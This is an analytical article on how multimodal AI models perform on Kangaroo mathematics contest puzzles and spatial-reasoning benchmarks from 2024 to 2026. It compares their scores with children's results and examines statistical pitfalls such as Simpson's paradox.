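|---|---|
| The model sees the open book and gives the row and column of each hole | Find the holes |
| The model gets the holes' positions as text, with no picture, and works out where they land | Reverse the positions |
| The holes appear on the page where they land, as outlines around the objects | Match places to objects |
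| The pattern of holes looks the same in a mirror | Everything except the reversal |

A model that did well on the last version and badly on ordinary books would have trouble with reversal. The program could also calculate the answer that results from forgetting the reversal and count how often the model gives that answer. This check would need only the replies the researcher already has.

Contest papers also occasionally test one step on its own. In another item on the Swedish Benjamin paper, with no holes or objects, pupils have to picture a number from behind. According to the answer key, the 0 looks the same but moves to third place, while the 2s and the 5 appear as mirror images. The number is presumably 2025, in which 0 is the second of four digits, so the picture-book rule gives its new position as 4 + 1 − 2 = 3.

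### Tests of paper folding

Psychologists have long used paper folding to measure spatial ability. The test taker sees someone fold a sheet and punch a hole through it, and must say where the holes will be once the sheet is unfolded. The rule for the picture book applies here too, except that the original hole remains and unfolding adds its mirror image. If someone folds the right half of a sheet over the left, then the top half down over the bottom, a hole punched in the bottom left corner goes through four layers. The first unfolding adds a hole in the top left corner, and the second copies both holes to the right edge, so the flat sheet has a hole in each corner.

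In multiple-choice versions, the difficulty depends largely on the wrong options. *Mind the Gap* (2025) offers three sheets: the correct one, one with a hole missing and one with the pattern mirrored. In *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025), a program makes the wrong options by mirroring, deleting, adding or moving holes so that they break the symmetry produced by the folds. A model may therefore pick out the only sheet whose holes are symmetrical about the creases, without working out where any hole came from. Children also use this legitimate method, but it doesn't require the ability the test is supposed to measure.

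*MentalBlackboard* (Yilmaz, Patel and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by removing the answer options. The model has to give the position, shape, size and direction of every hole on the unfolded sheet, and an answer counts as exact only if all of these are right. The sheet may be folded several times, sometimes diagonally, and in some problems it is rotated between steps. This is much harder than a typical children's puzzle with one or two folds.

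OpenAI's o3 did best, with 10.5% exact answers on 315 problems presented as images. GPT-5.1 got 0.3%, or one problem. When the researchers described the folds and the sheet in text instead, o3 reached 25%. The text version was also easier because it left out the direction of the holes, so the gain doesn't measure how much of o3's difficulty lay in reading the pictures.

Scoring the steps separately gives more useful results. Yilmaz and colleagues also had each model list the unfolding steps in order. In a version with 900 videos, o3 listed them correctly 24% of the time but got the holes exactly right only 8% of the time. So in at least two-thirds of the cases where it listed the steps correctly, it still described the holes wrongly. One cause appears to be reversal, since on the image problems o3 got about 62% of the credit for shape and size, which unfolding doesn't change, but 41% for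 location, which it does.

The researchers also gave models a worked example with the same folds, followed by a second sheet on which one property of the hole had changed. A model can solve these problems by comparing the two sheets without unfolding anything, and o3 got 71.6% right. The problems were also easier because they had at most two folds, but o3 could evidently read the drawings well enough to make the comparison.

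*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 388 visual problems based partly on textbooks for children under 12, includes folding puzzles closer to the contest's level. On these puzzles, 16 adults averaged 95.8%, Gemini 3 Pro 50.0%, GPT-5.2 45.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 5.6%. Each model's score is an average over several runs, and GPT-5.2's results had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points between runs. Chance could therefore explain the order of the two leading models, but not the gap between the adults and the models of January 2026.

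### Counting objects behind a box

The Norwegian puzzle in which a star and a sun cover two numbers closely resembles the task in *CAPTURe* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025). *CAPTURe* uses 924 photographs of objects in regular arrangements, with a black box covering some of the objects, and 1,250 simpler drawings of dots and squares. The model has to count all the objects, assuming that the pattern continues behind the box. In one photograph, the top row of four cans and the left column of three are visible, and the box covers the rest. Only six cans are visible, but the row and column determine the total, which is 4 × 3 = 12.

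*Beyond Visible Evidence* (2025) points out that this method works only for regular arrangements, and that natural scenes are often irregular. This limitation hardly matters for understanding contest puzzles, because a puzzle needs some such regularity to have a single answer.

Pothiraj and colleagues measured the size of the errors instead of the share of correct answers. For each picture, they divided the difference between the model's count and the true count by the sum of the two. Answering 11 for the twelve cans gives an error of 1/23, or 4%, and counting only the six visible cans gives 6/18, or 33%. On the photographs, GPT-4o's average error was 13.3% without the box and 14.8% with it. The average for four models rose from 21.1% to 27.4%. On a sample of 100 covered photographs, three students new to the task had an average error of 3.8%, compared with 14.1% for GPT-4o.

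Most of GPT-4o's error was therefore present before anything was hidden. CountGD, a counting program that can't infer hidden objects, had an error of 10.3% on 149 of the covered photographs. It did better than the vision-language models because it counted the visible objects more accurately. A total count is a poor measure of inference if a program that makes no inferences can score well on it.

To separate seeing from inferring, the researchers gave the models the positions of the objects as text. GPT-4o's error on the photographs fell from 14.8% to 9.2% when it was given the positions of the visible objects, and to 2.9% when it was also given the positions of the hidden ones and only had to count a list. So roughly 6 points of the original error came from reading the picture and another 6 from working out what was behind the box. The division isn't exact, because a list of the visible positions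 also makes the pattern easier to recognise. GPT-4o is also an old model now, so the method is of more lasting interest than the numbers.

### Counting blocks in three dimensions

Cube puzzles have produced some of the lowest scores. In the *BabyVision* problems on counting three-dimensional blocks, the adults got every answer right, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 20.5%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the need to infer hidden volume and keep a consistent picture of the whole structure in mind. Gemini 3 Pro did better on another kind of three-dimensional problem, scoring 66.7% on how an object looks from another side.

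*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests this explanation with computer-generated objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks. Each object appears in two views from opposite sides, and the paper reports only one object with a block hidden in both. Unlike the contest puzzle about floating cubes, this test needs no assumption about gravity. The solver has to combine the two views without counting any block twice. In the hardest counting task, the solver must give the correct number of blocks of every colour. Of 30 volunteers who each tried one object, 93.3% succeeded. The best of 16 models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 7.2% of objects.

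The researchers then showed one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the same blocks laid out as separate flat tiles, and its score rose from 3.0% to 52.4%. Many of the remaining errors came from confusing gold with yellow. When the researchers treated these as one colour, the model scored 89.8% on the tiles but only 6.0% on the objects. So the model could count coloured blocks when each was plainly visible. But the flat layout removes the overlaps, the second view and the object's depth all at once, so this comparison can't show which of them caused the low scores on the objects.

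The information needed for the count had reached the language part of Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers trained a small program, called a probe, to read the colour counts from the lists of numbers that the model's visual part passes to its language part. The probe got all the counts right for 65.0% of the objects. When the researchers trained only the language part on 800 examples, the model's score rose to 68.6%. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that such models simply cannot detect three-dimensional structure. For this model and this kind of object, the main difficulty was using the information the visual part had already captured, and a modest amount of training removed much of that difficulty.

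Scores can also depend heavily on how software prepares the image. *ResVision* (2026) describes a new method for resizing images and inspecting parts of them in context. On the 91 spatial problems in *BabyVision*, which include folding and block counting, the method raised the average score of four models from 39.7% to 68.1%. Some of those problems have no hidden parts, so the average doesn't show how much the models improved on folding or block counting in particular. But the puzzles themselves didn't change, so if a model can solve one once the image is resized, its earlier mistake probably didn't come from an inability to imagine what was hidden.

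## How well do models score, and how has that changed?

Models do much better on whole contest papers than on the folding and block-counting puzzles. In 2024, the best models correctly answered 40% to 50% of the items on one Kangaroo benchmark. In 2026, the best model correctly answered about 95% of the items on a different Kangaroo benchmark. The table lists the main results. The Claude models come from Anthropic, Qwen from Alibaba and Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot.

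| Benchmark | Published | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SMART-840 | 2024 | Claude-3 Sonnet about 46.6%, GPT-4o 42.5%, Claude-3 Opus 38.3%, Gemini-Pro 31.7% |
| Four-language set | 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash 58.8%, Qwen-VL 2.5 72B 54.6%, GPT-4o 48.2% |
| M3Kang, English version | January 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.4%, Claude 4 Sonnet 67.1%, Kimi-Thinking-2506 50.5%, GPT-4o 43.7% |
| MathArena Kangaroo 2025 | 2026 | GPT-5.5 94.9%, GPT-5.4 92.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 89.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 72.3% |

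### From 2024 to 2026

For SMART-840, Cherian and colleagues read all of GPT-4o's replies and marked any with unreasonable working as wrong, even if the answer was right. This gave an overall score of 42.5%, almost the same as the 42.4% from automatic marking.

The table has a mistake in the row for Claude-3 Sonnet. It lists a mean of 49.7%, but the accuracies for the six grade groups average about 46.6%. The figure for grades 11–12 is also 49.7%, so someone probably copied it into the column for the mean. With the corrected mean, Sonnet still scores higher than GPT-4o, but by about 4 percentage points instead of 7.

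The open models, which anyone can download and run, did no better than guessing, which would score about 20%. InternLM-XComposer2 got 19.1%, InternVL-Chat 17.6%, LLaVA-NeXT 15.6% and XGen-MM 8.0%. They often failed to answer in the requested format, which helps explain the lowest scores. Yet three of the four had scored nearly 60% on MathVista, a popular collection of mathematical questions about pictures, so a good result there was a poor guide to how a model would do on a contest paper.

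Text-only items were already much easier for models. Cherian and colleagues gave those items to o1-preview, an OpenAI model that couldn't take images but was trained to reason at length before answering. Its results for the six grade groups work out to 90% correct on about 259 items, compared with 63% for GPT-4o.

M3Kang provides the clearest evidence of progress on puzzles with and without pictures combined, because Torres-Camps and colleagues tested older and newer models on the same set. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, scored almost 33 points higher than GPT-4o, from 2024. Some open models had also improved a great deal. Kimi-Thinking-2506, with 16 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), beat GPT-4o by about 7 points in English. On SMART-840, InternVL-Chat had trailed GPT-4o by 25 points despite having 40 billion parameters.

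The four-language set shows the same change, with Alibaba's open Qwen-VL 2.5 72B ahead of GPT-4o. But open models had become too varied to judge as a group. Igualde-Sáez and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, and the version with 11 billion parameters scored only 15.7%.

In 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues reported scores on MathArena's 168 Kangaroo items. GPT-5.5 got about 9 wrong, GPT-5.4 about 13, Gemini 3.1 Pro about 18 and Claude Opus 4.6 about 47. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, is the newest model in that comparison. For later models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, Dekoninck and colleagues report results on research mathematics instead. Those models may well do better than GPT-5.5 on the children's puzzles, but research scores can't replace Kangaroo scores, particularly as the research questions contain no pictures.

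### Why the scores do not form one curve

The best scores on the three benchmarks, about 47%, 76% and 95%, don't form a reliable trend because the tests differed. The puzzles came first from US papers, then from Catalan ones, then from an Albanian one, and the way models received them changed each time. The proportion of items with pictures also changed. Publication dates can also mislead, since GPT-4o's M3Kang score appeared in January 2026, more than a year and a half after the model's release.

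Researchers tested GPT-4o on three of the earlier sets, which allows a rough comparison between them. It scored 42.5%, 43.7% and 48.2%, which suggests that the sets were about equally hard for it. They look even more alike after adjusting for how much the items with pictures count towards each score. The 48.2% on the four-language set is a plain average of eight accuracies, one with pictures and one without for each language, so the two kinds of item count equally. On SMART-840, GPT-4o got about 34% of the image-text items and 63% of the text-only items right, so counting the two kinds equally would give it a score of about 48.5%.

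In M3Kang, 53% of the items have pictures. If GPT-4o had done as well on each kind of item, with and without pictures, as it did on SMART-840, it would have scored about 47.5%. It scored 43.7%, so M3Kang was probably slightly harder for it. Easier puzzles therefore don't explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 76.4%. This comparison is approximate because OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times and the researchers may have tested different versions.

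MathArena's Kangaroo results can't be linked in this way because they don't include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro or any other model from the three earlier sets. The Kangaroo scores alone don't show how much of the rise from 76% to 95% came from better models and how much from different puzzles.

### The longer record on MATH-Vision

MATH-Vision has kept the same problems since 2024, so its results give a more continuous record, although only about half of the problems come from Kangaroo. In the table below, the scores up to August 2025 come from the official *MATH-Vision* (2024) leaderboard, and the 2026 scores come from a comparison that Kimi (2026), Moonshot's model team, published with its Kimi K3 model.

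| Date of entry or report | Model | Without tools | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | GPT-4V, with written reasoning | 24.0% | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 30.4% | |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.0% | |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o1 | 60.3% | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 72.0% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.7% | 97.1% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 92.2% | 96.8% |
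| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 94.3% | 97.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 94.8% | 98.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.8% | 97.8% |

Different teams ran these tests, with different prompts and settings, so small differences between rows mean little. Moonshot had a commercial interest in the comparison, though two competitors scored higher than its own model in its figures.

The best score rose fastest between mid-2024 and March 2025, when it almost doubled. In the same period, developers began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, which had this training, scored twice as high as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model without this training, reached 47.3%. The models differ in other ways too, but the training probably accounts for a good part of the gain.

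Smaller models improved as well. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B, with 7 billion parameters, scored 16.3% in August 2024. A year later the leaderboard listed GLM-4.1V, with 9 billion parameters, at 54.4%, more than twice GPT-4V's score when the benchmark came out.

MATH-Vision also helps compare the M3Kang and MathArena results. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.3% on MATH-Vision and GPT-5.5 scored 92.2%, a difference of about 19 points. Their Kangaroo scores differ by almost the same amount, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 76.4% on M3Kang and GPT-5.5 at 94.9% on MathArena. This is only a rough check, but it suggests that most of the rise between the two Kangaroo sets came from better models, not easier puzzles.

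### What tools add

In the results with Python, the model could write and run short programs while working on a problem, for example to enlarge part of a picture or try every possible arrangement in a counting puzzle. These are different abilities, and the scores don't show which one helped more.

Python raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 10.4 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 2.0. The five models in Kimi's comparison are up to 9.1 points apart without tools but within 1.8 points of one another with Python, which also moves Claude Fable 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. At 98.6%, Fable 5 gets about 43 of the 3,040 problems wrong, so few that faulty problems could affect the ranking.

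The score with tools is the better guide to whether a model can solve a puzzle in ordinary use, but the score without tools allows a closer comparison with children, who have only pencil and paper.

In January 2026, models did badly on BabyVision's folding and block-counting problems, in which some of the information is hidden. By July, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5% on BabyVision as a whole and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.9%, both with Python, according to Kimi's model card. These totals cover many kinds of visual problem, so they don't show how much models improved on folding and block counting. But they are high enough that the January scores should no longer be used to describe the best models.

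### Differences between languages

A model's score also depends on the language of the puzzle. Torres-Camps and colleagues grouped the languages they tested by share of web content, a rough measure of how much training text exists in each.

| Model | English | At least 1% of the web | 0.1% to 1% | Under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4% | 76.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67.1% | 63.3% | 63.7% | 59.2% |
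| Kimi-Thinking-2506 | 50.5% | 45.8% | 46.7% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 41.5% | 43.7% | 36.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro does about as well in rarer languages, such as Swahili and Maltese, as in English, but Kimi-Thinking-2506 falls almost to chance level in them. Kimi-Thinking-2506 beats GPT-4o in English but scores 12 points lower in the rarest group of languages, so a ranking based on English alone would mislead a teacher in Malta.

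For small models, much of the loss seems to come from the wording rather than the mathematics. Torres-Camps and colleagues used a separate program to translate each question into English, then gave Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B both versions. With the translations, the score gap between the most and least common groups of languages shrank from 12.3 points to 3.1. Translation would not have helped much if the model had been unable to do the mathematics.

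### Why MathArena retired its Kangaroo set

Dekoninck and colleagues gave two reasons for retiring the set. Contamination is the easier one to understand, because the puzzles date from spring 2025 and the four models they tested date from 2026.

Whether the benchmark is saturated depends on the models being compared. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differ by about four items out of 168, too few to say much about which is better. But Claude Opus 4.6 got five times as many wrong as GPT-5.5, so the benchmark could still reveal a large weakness in a leading model in 2026. Smaller models probably had even more room to improve.

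### Does visual reasoning still lag behind?

Dekoninck and colleagues compare the high Kangaroo scores with results on problems that have short final answers and no pictures, such as those from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Both competitions are for strong high-school students. The researchers don't take the high Kangaroo scores as evidence that models have mastered visual reasoning.

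| Model | Final-answer problems | Kangaroo 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 72.3% |

Three of the four models did better on Kangaroo. Dekoninck and colleagues argue that the margin should have been much larger, because people find Kangaroo much easier than AIME or HMMT. They conclude that models have more trouble with visual reasoning than with final-answer problems.

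The two columns are a poor basis for this conclusion because both averages mix problems of very different difficulty. The final-answer average appears to include two sets, Apex and Apex Shortlist, which Dekoninck and colleagues built in August 2025 from competition problems that leading models got wrong. Apex contains 12 problems that four models failed on every attempt, and the Shortlist contains 48 that at least one model failed at least once. Including them lowers the average regardless of how hard AIME is.

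The effect reverses the comparison for GPT-5.5. It scored 97% on both AIME and HMMT, while the best scores on Apex and the Shortlist were 80% and 94%. The average of those four figures is 92%, close to the 92.3% in the table. Without the two Apex sets, GPT-5.5 did about 2 points worse on the children's contest than on AIME and HMMT. That fits Dekoninck and colleagues' argument better than their table does, but 2 points is only three or four Kangaroo items.

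The Kangaroo average also combines all six grade groups and includes text-only puzzles. So some of the errors may have been on hard puzzles for 17-year-olds that need no picture, though even on those a model could have misread the words in the screenshot.

Claude Opus 4.6's results are much stronger evidence of a weakness with pictures. It scored 72.3% on Kangaroo, where guessing alone would score 20%, and 78.3% on the final-answer problems, where guessing would score almost nothing. A few faulty items can't explain why a model that can solve much of an olympiad-level test made 47 errors on a contest for schoolchildren. Claude's weakness with pictures seems to have shrunk since then, as Opus 4.8 scored 86.7% on MATH-Vision without tools.

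Some results by subject also support the idea of a lag, at least for 2025. Step R1-V-Mini, which scored 56.6% overall on MATH-Vision, solved 66.5% of the angle problems, while the human volunteers averaged 33.5%. On counting problems, it scored 28.4% and the volunteers averaged 98.5%. Finding an angle often requires only calculation once the solver has read the labels. Counting the objects in a drawing requires almost no mathematics, but the solver has to see each object and keep track of it.

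Dekoninck and colleagues offer a similar explanation after examining the models' replies. They found that the models often made mistakes on puzzles that a person would solve by picturing the change without putting it into words. They suggest, as one possibility, that models trained mainly on text describe the picture in words and then reason from the description. In a puzzle about a folded flap, a small error in the description would be enough to produce a wrong answer. This explanation is plausible, but the scores don't test it.

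A better test would compare a model's accuracy on items with and without pictures, within the same grade group. MathArena publishes the models' replies, so anyone could start by checking how many of GPT-5.5's roughly nine errors were on items that need the picture.

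## Can a model's score be compared with a child's?

Two of the Kangaroo benchmarks, SMART-840 and M3Kang, include question-by-question results from children who sat the real contest. In 2024, every model tested on SMART-840 scored below the average US entrant. In January 2026, the best model tested on M3Kang outranked more than 99% of Catalan pupils at most levels. Better models explain only part of this difference, because GPT-4o was tested on both benchmarks and also ranked far higher among the Catalan pupils than among the American ones.

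### American children in 2024

The children in Cherian and colleagues' records had an average accuracy of 64.2%, ranging from 58.8% in grade 1 to 70.1% in grade 4. No model matched them in any grade. Claude-3 Sonnet came closest, with 51.6% on the papers for grades 1 and 2, about 7 points behind the first-graders and 16 behind the second-graders.

The researchers also worked out where each model's points on the 2024 papers would have ranked it among the children. The table gives these rankings as percentiles, roughly the share of children who did no better than the model.

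| Grade | GPT-4o | Claude-3 Sonnet | Claude-3 Opus | Gemini-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.4 | 71.1 | 20.6 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 45.7 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 49.2 | 2.5 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 13.2 | 30.2 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 44.3 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 35.6 |
| 6 | 29.0 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 21.9 |
| 7 | 46.4 | 16.5 | 34.3 | 14.4 |
| 8 | 39.7 | 12.9 | 28.9 | 10.0 |
| 9 | 23.8 | 72.7 | 7.1 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 16.8 | 59.0 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
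| 11 | 21.1 | 34.8 | 39.8 | 43.7 |
| 12 | 29.2 | 50.0 | 54.6 | 56.9 |

Two grades sit each paper, so a model's score has a different percentile in each grade. On the paper for the youngest children, GPT-4o scored at least as well as 57% of first-graders but 30% of second-graders. Cherian and colleagues also give national ranks, such as 49th for GPT-4o in grade 1. These ranks must count distinct scores rather than children, because a model in the middle of several thousand first-graders can't be 49th among them.

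Models compare better with children by percentile than by average score. On five years of papers for grades 9 and 10, Claude-3 Sonnet got 46.7% of the items right, against 64.2% for ninth-graders. Yet on the 2024 paper it scored higher than almost 73% of ninth-graders. The model may have been lucky that year, but only unusually good luck would explain so large a difference.

A likelier reason is how the researchers calculated the children's accuracy. For each item, they divided the number of correct responses by the number of attempts. If a blank doesn't count as an attempt, this raises the children's figure. Suppose 100 children sit a paper, 60 answer the last item and 39 get it right. Their accuracy on that item is 65%, although only 39% of the children solved it. But when a model gave no usable answer, the researchers generally marked it wrong. So the children's average of 64.2% probably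 overstates the share of items a typical entrant solved, and the real gap in 2024 was probably smaller than the published one.

### Catalan pupils and newer models

Torres-Camps and colleagues had results for more than 68,000 pupils aged 10 to 18 who took the 2024 contest in Catalonia. They compared pupils and models on 114 items at eight levels, about 14 per level. The contest deducts points for wrong answers, so pupils have a reason to leave items blank, but the models were told to choose an option every time. To allow for this, the researchers gave each pupil one-fifth of a correct answer for every blank, which is the average score from random guessing. A pupil with 8 right, 1 wrong and 5 blank would score 9 out of 14.

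Counting each blank as a one-in-five guess is fairer than ignoring the blanks, but it probably still underrates cautious pupils. A pupil who has ruled out three of the five options but leaves the question blank gets credit for a one-in-five guess, when guessing between the remaining two would have given a one-in-two chance of being right.

The next table shows the percentiles for the English version of the items, with level 0 for the youngest pupils.

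| Level | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet | Kimi-Thinking-2506 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7 | 72.4 | 47.3 | 36.8 |
| 1 | 95.7 | 86.0 | 57.5 | 47.3 |
| 2 | 97.6 | 93.6 | 73.8 | 61.8 |
| 3 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| 4 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 95.3 | 89.4 |
| 5 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.5 | 89.3 |
| 6 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 95.4 | 77.0 |
| 7 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 78.1 | 61.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro never came first, but from level 3 upwards it outscored all but a few pupils in a thousand. All four models did worst against the youngest pupils.

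In the same contest year, a model can score better than about 90% of children in one place and worse than most children in another. GPT-4o, the only model in both percentile tables, never got above the 57th percentile in the United States but was around the 90th at three of the Catalan levels. Its accuracy was about 43% on both benchmarks, so the difference must come mainly from the children and how the researchers did the scoring. Catalonia has about 8 million people, yet its contest had 68,000 entrants, more than the whole US contest, so its entrants are probably much closer to ordinary pupils than the American ones are.

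### Do models do better on papers for older children?

Cherian and colleagues found that several models scored higher on the papers for older children, although they expected a system that reasons as people do to score lower on them. GPT-4o scored 42.5% in grades 1–2 and 50.0% in grades 11–12, while Gemini-Pro scored 25.8% and 41.3%. This result is the basis for the claim that models lack the foundations for young children's problems.

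The paper also gives accuracy separately for image-text and text-only items. The children's figures in this breakdown match those for the older grade in each pair.

| | Grades 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 | 11–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text-only share of the items** | 10.8% | 15.0% | 17.3% | 35.3% | 48.0% | 51.3% |
| **Image-text items** | | | | | | |
| Children | 68.0% | 69.9% | 65.6% | 64.8% | 71.2% | 65.2% |
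| GPT-4o | 36.4% | 30.4% | 31.5% | 38.1% | 32.1% | 32.9% |
| Claude-3 Sonnet | 45.8% | 40.2% | 35.5% | 35.1% | 32.1% | 30.1% |
| Gemini-Pro | 20.6% | 19.6% | 21.8% | 21.6% | 21.8% | 20.5% |
| **Text-only items** | | | | | | |
| Children | 64.5% | 70.9% | 64.7% | 63.5% | 67.2% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.3% | 72.2% | 57.7% | 62.3% | 55.6% | 66.2% |
| Claude-3 Sonnet | 100% | 77.8% | 57.7% | 56.6% | 62.5% | 62.3% |
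| Gemini-Pro | 69.2% | 72.2% | 42.3% | 47.2% | 58.3% | 61.0% |

Between the youngest and the oldest grade group, GPT-4o got worse on image-text items and also got worse on text-only items. Its overall score still went up. The percentages correspond to these numbers of items:

| GPT-4o | Image-text | Text-only | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 1–2 | 39 of 107 (36.4%) | 12 of 13 (92.3%) | 51 of 120 (42.5%) |
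| Grades 11–12 | 24 of 73 (32.9%) | 51 of 77 (66.2%) | 75 of 150 (50.0%) |

An overall score is the accuracy on each kind of item, weighted by how common that kind is:

- Grades 1–2: 0.892 × 36.4 + 0.108 × 92.3 = 32.5 + 10.0 = 42.5
- Grades 11–12: 0.487 × 32.9 + 0.513 × 66.2 = 16.0 + 34.0 = 50.0

GPT-4o did far better on text-only items than on items with diagrams, and the share of text-only items grew from 11% in the papers for grades 1–2 to 51% in those for the oldest group. Its overall score was therefore higher on the oldest group's papers, even though its accuracy was lower on both kinds of item. With the same mix of items as the papers for grades 1–2, GPT-4o would have scored about 36.5% on the oldest group's papers, 6 points less than it scored on those for grades 1–2.

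This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every subgroup can reverse when the subgroups are combined, if their proportions change. Gemini-Pro is an even clearer example. It stayed at chance level on image-text items in every grade group and fell from 69% to 61% on text-only items. Its overall score rose by more than 15 points entirely because the proportions of the two item types changed.

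These figures remove the evidence that GPT-4o was worse at puzzles for young children, but they don't prove it was better at them. There were only 13 text-only items in grades 1–2, so two more mistakes would have cut its 92% to 77%, and chance could easily explain the small drop on image-text items. There is some evidence that Claude-3 Sonnet did better on puzzles for younger children, as Cherian and colleagues had expected. Its accuracy on image-text items fell with each step up in grade, from 45.8% to 30.1%.

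Cherian and colleagues mention the growing number of text-only items in older children's papers as a possible cause, but still call the low scores on young children's papers unsettling. The low scores were real, but the models of 2024 had difficulty with pictures, which are most common in the youngest children's papers.

M3Kang is a useful check because Torres-Camps and colleagues published the grade trends separately for text-only and image-text items. As in SMART-840, models generally scored higher at higher levels, the lower levels had more pictures, and accuracy on text-only items tended to fall as the level rose. But on image-text items, most of the models did better at higher levels, Gemini 2.5 Pro most clearly. The changing mix of items therefore explains only part of the overall rise, as the researchers point out.

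They looked through the items for another explanation. At the lower levels, the image-text items mostly test visual understanding. At the higher levels, the text tends to describe the figure, and the reasoning is more abstract, so a model can answer without relying on the picture.

If that is right, the same effect may occur among the image-text items. Suppose a model solves 40% of the items that need the picture and 80% of those that can be solved from the words alone. If the second type makes up a tenth of the image-text items at the lowest level and half at the highest, the model's accuracy rises from 44% to 60%, even though its accuracy on each type stays the same. Researchers can sort the items into these two types with tests that withhold the picture.

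### What makes an item hard for children

An average score doesn't show which items the children got wrong. Test designers describe each item with two numbers. The difficulty index is the share of test-takers who answer the item correctly, so a high value means an easy item. The discrimination index is the share of top scorers who answer it correctly minus the share of bottom scorers who do. Cherian and colleagues used the top and bottom fifths of the children for this comparison.

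If 60 of 100 children get an item right, its difficulty index is 0.60. If those 60 include 18 of the 20 top scorers and 6 of the 20 bottom scorers, its discrimination index is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and the item separates strong entrants from weak ones very well. Another item with 60 correct answers might have 13 from the top group and 11 from the bottom group. Its discrimination index would be only 0.10, perhaps because the wording is confusing or many children guessed.

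Research on the contest suggests that children find some items hard because a wrong answer comes to mind too easily. Donner and Lerchenberger, in *Das Phänomen der Falle beim Känguru-Wettbewerb*, studied the answers of Austrian entrants in grade 3 and above in the 2015 to 2019 contests. They called a wrong option a trap if it drew at least 40% of all answers and at least twice as many as the right one. They found 64 items with a trap.

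In one of them, for grades 3 and 4, a full glass of water weighs 400 grams and an empty one 100 grams, and the child must find the weight of a half-full one. The water weighs 300 grams, so half of it plus the glass weighs 250 grams. Only 19.9% of the answers were right, while 48.3% were 200 grams, half of the full weight. In another, for grades 7 and 8, a hotel has 350 sunny days a year, and the child must find how many days a guest has to stay to be certain of two sunny days in a row. Almost half of the answers were 17 days, which is enough if the 15 rainy days are consecutive. But the rainy days could also alternate with 16 sunny ones, which makes 31 days without two sunny days in a row, so the guest needs 32. Only 13.1% of the answers were right, well below chance level.

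*On the Math Kangaroo Finland* (2023) examined nine tests of 21 problems each, taken by pupils in grades 4 to 9, and found 58 wrong options that were chosen more often than the right answer. The researchers most often attributed these choices to estimation, meaning that pupils relied on a familiar association instead of working the problem out. Misconceptions, half of them about geometry, also contributed, especially among the younger pupils.

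A model may not share all these difficulties. If it writes out the subtraction in the glass problem, it is much less likely to fall for the trap. Donner and Lerchenberger think the tight time limit makes speed and intuition important for children, but a model doesn't have that limit. But a model may misread a drawing that no child would misread.

### Do models and children struggle with the same items?

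Cherian and colleagues tested this by correlating the difficulty index with the models' answers, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, 0 would mean no relation, and a negative value would mean that models tended to solve the problems children failed. For GPT-4o, Gemini-Pro and Claude-3, the correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.27 across the twelve grades. The researchers concluded that models and children find different problems difficult.

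The correlations are weak, but each comes from only 120 or 150 items. GPT-4o's correlation for grade 1 is r = 0.14, from 120 items. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is to convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is 0.141 here, with a standard error of 1/√(120 − 3), or 0.092. Taking 1.96 standard errors either side of z and converting back to r gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.31. With 150 items, it would run from −0.02 to 0.29. One paper's data are therefore consistent with either no relation or a modest one.

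Across all six papers, GPT-4o's correlations average about 0.14, and with 840 items the interval narrows to roughly 0.07 to 0.20. The correlation is small but clearly above zero, so GPT-4o was slightly more likely to succeed on the items that children found easier.

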